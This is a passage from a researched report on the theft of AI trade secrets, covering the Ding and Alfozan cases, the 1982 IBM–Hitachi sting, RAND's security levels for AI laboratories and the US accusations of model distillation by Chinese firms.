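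For now, Ding stands convicted of stealing Google's secrets but not of doing so for China. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press report. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

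On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets. The Treasury's notice, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), blocks the property of MiraclePlus's investment funds, prohibits almost all transactions with them except the import of goods, and bars Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt.

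The sanctions could hurt MiraclePlus, which never stood trial, more than the criminal case hurt Ding. They don't add evidence that Ding was working for the Chinese government, because the State Department cited the theft itself as the reason for them. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

### The recorder at OpenAI

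On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had hidden it in toilet paper. The company determined that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted.

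OpenAI removed the recorder and referred the matter to the FBI. The company said it used its internal AI models to identify the person responsible, according to *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The suspect, Abdulrahman Alfozan, was a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and permanent US resident who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Security cameras showed him on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. Prosecutors say he went back on 5 October to retrieve the recorder, and they released an image of a man looking behind the television.

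Agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. Investigators say they found a similar device in his bag. The FBI also alleges that he spent about a month using an AI assistant to look for information about meeting-room calendars. No one has reported an undercover purchase.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Because the charge covers using a device to intercept conversations, or trying to, prosecutors need not prove that he obtained a trade secret or meant to help a foreign government. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character,'*). Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal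 report. He remained in custody, with another hearing due on 17 November.

While the FBI was still investigating, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement does not cover what people said in the room. According to the complaint, meetings there often dealt with proprietary research, product plans and technical progress, so a recording could have contained algorithmic insights.

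Nobody has shown publicly that any recording left the company. If the prosecutors' account is right, OpenAI had removed the recorder before Alfozan came back for it. This doesn't rule out earlier recordings, given the second device and his earlier visits to the area. In late October OpenAI was still examining what the recorder might have captured.

### The alleged Saudi connection

Prosecutors say that Alfozan often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom they have not named. According to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*, this person tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI project, writing that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan seemed to agree but indicated that he would stay at OpenAI until his shares vested. Their last known exchange was on 5 October, the day he allegedly went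 back for the recorder.

Alfozan also had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Prosecutors allege that after his arrest, his wife and baby left the United States on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The defence replied that the official was the wife's brother-in-law, that he had used no military money, and that Alfozan often booked one-way flights.

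The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover Alfozan's entire bail bond. The offer troubled the judge, Alex Tse, who compared it to a blank check. On 19 October Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). To make that ruling, Tse did not have to decide whether Alfozan had spied for anyone.

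The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 26 October that the FBI was considering economic espionage charges and that the authorities were also considering trade secret theft charges. Investigators wanted to know whether Alfozan, without being recruited, had gathered information to offer to the Saudi government. One of his lawyers, William Pernik, said he had received no indication that more charges were coming.

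Chhabria's pretrial ruling and the Second Circuit's decision support the idea that an unsolicited offer to a government could be enough. But Ding's acquittal suggests that prosecutors would need strong evidence of what Alfozan meant to do with the recordings when he made them. The messages reported so far are about a job in Saudi Arabia, and none mentions a recorder or OpenAI's secrets.

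## How far the 1982 case applies to AI laboratories

Historians have mostly told the 1982 case as a story about trade rivalry. Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), a history of the semiconductor industry, covers the sting in a chapter on Japanese competition. Miller describes Naruse paying for a false badge and Hayashi proposing a consulting contract, and uses the episode to illustrate American suspicions that Japanese companies were competing unfairly. Popular lists of corporate espionage cases tend to give it a paragraph, as an anecdote about a company caught buying secrets.

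No writer on AI security appears to rely on the case at length. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask what precedents exist for protecting algorithmic secrets, but they point to secrecy laws and export controls. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, use other examples in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, including a Soviet listening device hidden in a gift to the US embassy in Moscow. There is no established debate over the precedent, so arguments for and against it must come from comparing the records.

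### What carries over

Hitachi was a respectable manufacturer with a legitimate American business, yet it paid for documents stamped "IBM Secret". An AI laboratory that watches only for criminals and foreign spies could miss a buyer like that.

In both the 1982 case and Ding's case at Google, an insider took the secrets (if prosecutors were right about Cadet) and an outsider raised the alarm. Neither IBM's security budget nor Google's monitoring software had uncovered the main theft. Paley reported Hitachi even though it was an important client. A laboratory can copy this part of the precedent at little expense by making it easy for consultants, suppliers and investors to report a suspicious offer.

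The sting also produced evidence of who wanted the secrets and why, which computer logs rarely contain. The FBI recorded Hitachi's staff for months and drew in a factory head, and the company pleaded guilty. Ding's judge threw out the espionage charges because no evidence at trial tied his colleagues in China to the Chinese government. An undercover agent negotiating with those colleagues might have found out who expected to benefit. But that would have required Google to discover the theft much earlier and the colleagues to want something from the agent.

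### Old designs and stolen weights

IBM's secrets lost value within months. In 1982 The Christian Science Monitor described a business in which even a slight delay could leave a mainframe maker unable to compete. Hitachi also had to develop and manufacture machines from the designs, which gave the FBI time to investigate and later let IBM inspect new products before they went on sale.

A thief can use stolen model weights immediately. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, whoever has the file can run and adapt the model without further research. If the FBI spent seven months on a sting, as it did with Hitachi, the thief could be using the model the whole time, and no court could recall copies that had spread.

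This objection is weaker for algorithmic insights, which are more like the workbooks. A stolen training method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, and some methods stay valuable for only weeks. Others could improve every later model a rival builds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company that was 16 months behind and stole all the techniques it lacked could match its old results with a quarter of the computing power.

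The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights from frontier models, the most advanced AI models, as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because thefts can go undetected. In the 1982 case, IBM learned where its binders had gone only because the buyer mentioned them.

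### Thefts that a sting would miss

A sting can catch only people who try to buy secrets. A hacker who copies the weights from a server has no reason to deal with a broker, and neither does an employee who wants to use the secrets in his own company, as Ding did.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain algorithmic insights. Only seven, including bribery, extortion and drawing out a researcher in conversation, work mainly through people. The rest include exploiting software flaws, tampering with equipment before delivery and reading screens through a window. A sting could plausibly expose a few of the 44, chiefly bribery and approaches to former employees.

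Some thefts do lead to a sale, however. A thief who can't use an insight may offer it to someone with more computing power, and agents can pose as the buyer instead of the seller, much as Tecmar's president did for IBM. But the secrets may already have left the laboratory by then, so a sting can only supplement its other security measures.

Spies can use front companies like Glenmar Associates against AI laboratories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of front companies that offer consulting services or propose joint research to extract technical knowledge.

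### The bait

IBM could risk handing over real designs because it would soon be selling the products, but an AI laboratory that used its best model as bait could permanently lose control of it.

Under current law, agents have less need to use real secrets as bait. The Economic Espionage Act covers attempts and conspiracies as well as completed thefts. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), which arose from an FBI sting over the manufacture of the cancer drug Taxol, a federal appeals court held that prosecutors charging attempt or conspiracy need not prove that the material was really a trade secret. Agents could therefore offer outdated or altered documents, or arrest the buyer before handing anything over.

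A sting is difficult in practice because a careful buyer will want a sample, and Hitachi's engineers could tell whether a document was useful. Fake weights would be particularly hard to pass off because the buyer could run the model and see how well it performed.

Altered documents are more promising. For laboratories facing the strongest attackers, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest "canary traps", slightly different versions of a training recipe or internal document given to different groups of staff. If one version turns up outside, the laboratory knows which group leaked it. They propose the traps for tracing leaks, but an altered recipe could also serve as bait. The buyer might need an expensive training run to check it.

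### Who can be punished

Hitachi had a lot to lose in the United States, where it sold computers and American courts could fine it. A foreign intelligence service has no sales to lose and no products for the victim to inspect. Even Japan, an American ally with an extradition treaty, did not send any of the accused employees to the United States for trial, and the United States has no such treaty with China.

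The US government can impose penalties without a trial, as it did when it sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus. Such penalties matter to a company that wants American investors or suppliers, but much less to one that has already given up on them. The precedent fits best where the suspect lives in the United States, like Ding and Alfozan, or where the buyer does business there. The buyer's home country may also be friendly to the United States, as in the OpenAI case, where the alleged connection is with Saudi Arabia.

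Specialists do not seem to think the present threat of punishment is enough. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would do most for AI security. The experts' first choice was a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and their second was better sharing of information about threats and incidents. The paper also calls for governments to give laboratories classified intelligence about threats and help them vet staff. It discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

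### Keeping knowledge in separate compartments

IBM's secrets were in binders that somebody had to carry out. AI researchers' knowledge is also in code, chat messages and their own memories, and a valuable idea may take only a few minutes to explain. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human sources the most serious threat. They were especially worried about employees who give something away at a conference or a party without realising it. The ranking reflects the judgement of 20 people, only one of whom was listed as an expert in AI research, and is not based on a count of thefts.

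The report recommends compartmentalization as the main defence, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. The report also sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the level before.

| Level | Attacker and budget | How the company divides knowledge | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, up to $1,000 | No special division | Very little |
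| 2 | A professional hacker, up to $10,000 | Managers share research only with teams that need it | Small |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders, up to $1 million | Named compartments with lists of authorised staff | No personal devices or USB drives for research |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Travel rules, searches on leaving, reporting of personal relationships |
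| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, up to $1 billion | Nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments | No remote work, and possibly living on site |

Hitachi would belong at level 3. It was an industrial spy, and Hayashi claimed authority to spend up to $1 million, though that would be several times as much in today's money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think ordinary companies can reach level 3, since defence contractors already work in much this way. A laboratory could probably defend itself against another Hitachi without becoming a military facility.

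The 1982 case also suggests that compartments can help catch thieves. Hitachi was caught because it had an incomplete set of workbooks and went looking for the rest, though no source shows whether IBM's access rules had limited what Cadet could take. A thief with an incomplete set of AI techniques might also come back for more, although a single good technique can be useful by itself.

Levels 4 and 5 would disrupt research far more. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects, which strict compartments prevent. Level 5 would also limit the most sensitive work to people cleared by a single government, a serious problem for laboratories that recruit internationally. The experts mostly agreed that these measures would protect secrets and slow research, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the delay.

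### What the laboratories have done

AI companies have started to recruit people with intelligence experience, as IBM did when it employed Callahan, who had worked for the FBI. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to its board. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited which employees could see or discuss new projects, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and moved some of its technology to computers cut off from other networks. These measures resemble parts of RAND's security levels 3 and 4.

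Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced stronger protection for the models' weights in May 2025. The new measures required a second person to approve some kinds of access and limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. The speed limit works because weights are enormous files that would take a long time to copy out, but it would not stop someone from leaving with an idea written in a notebook.

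The alleged bugging of OpenAI's conference room shows that such measures can leave gaps. OpenAI found the recorder much sooner than IBM or Google learned of their losses, but someone had already got it into the room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list hidden microphones in meeting rooms among their 44 methods, as one of six they added specifically for algorithmic insights.

### Distillation and lawful copying

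The nearest equivalent in AI to lawfully taking apart an IBM computer is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The company doesn't need the other model's weights or a source inside the laboratory that built it.

American companies and officials made increasingly serious accusations about this in 2026. In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. TechRadar reported that the State Department later told its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments.

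In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted and described how it disguised its requests. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

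The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. DeepSeek had said in 2025 that it did not train its R1 model on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI, though web pages in its data might have contained text from OpenAI's models. In talks with the United States in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

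Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Even heavy use of distillation would not show how much it helped, because the companies also do their own research.

The Chinese officials have a point about distillation. The American agencies accept that it can be legitimate and object to the misuse of accounts and to proxies that hide where requests come from, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Breaking those terms may be a breach of contract, but it is not automatically a crime.

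Trade-secret law is also unclear here. The federal statute allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it, but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. Opening thousands of accounts under false names might count as misrepresentation, but the laboratory would still have to show that the answers it sold to customers revealed something secret. Copyright, which IBM used against Fujitsu, is also a doubtful basis for a claim because American law protects only works with a human author.

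### Could licensing and inspection work?

A laboratory could offer a rival a deal like the ones IBM made with Hitachi and Fujitsu. The rival would pay to train on the outputs of the laboratory's model, and an independent auditor would check the rival's training data. The auditor would need the training records, since it may be impossible to tell from a finished model where its abilities came from. The secured facility in the Fujitsu settlement, with its outside supervisor, is a useful example because it gave a competitor access to some information but not all of it.

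Such a deal could work between companies that are subject to the same courts, or where the rival wants continued access to new models. It is much less likely to work with the six Chinese companies. Hitachi and Fujitsu needed IBM's cooperation because their customers ran IBM software, whereas a company that has finished distilling a model can sell the result without further help from the laboratory.

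The US government would probably object to a licence as well. IBM mainly wanted to protect its sales, and royalties could compensate it for some of its losses. American officials also want to keep China from catching up in AI, and they restrict exports of advanced chips for that reason. Reuters notes that distillation could weaken those restrictions, and a licence would let Chinese companies distil models openly for a fee.
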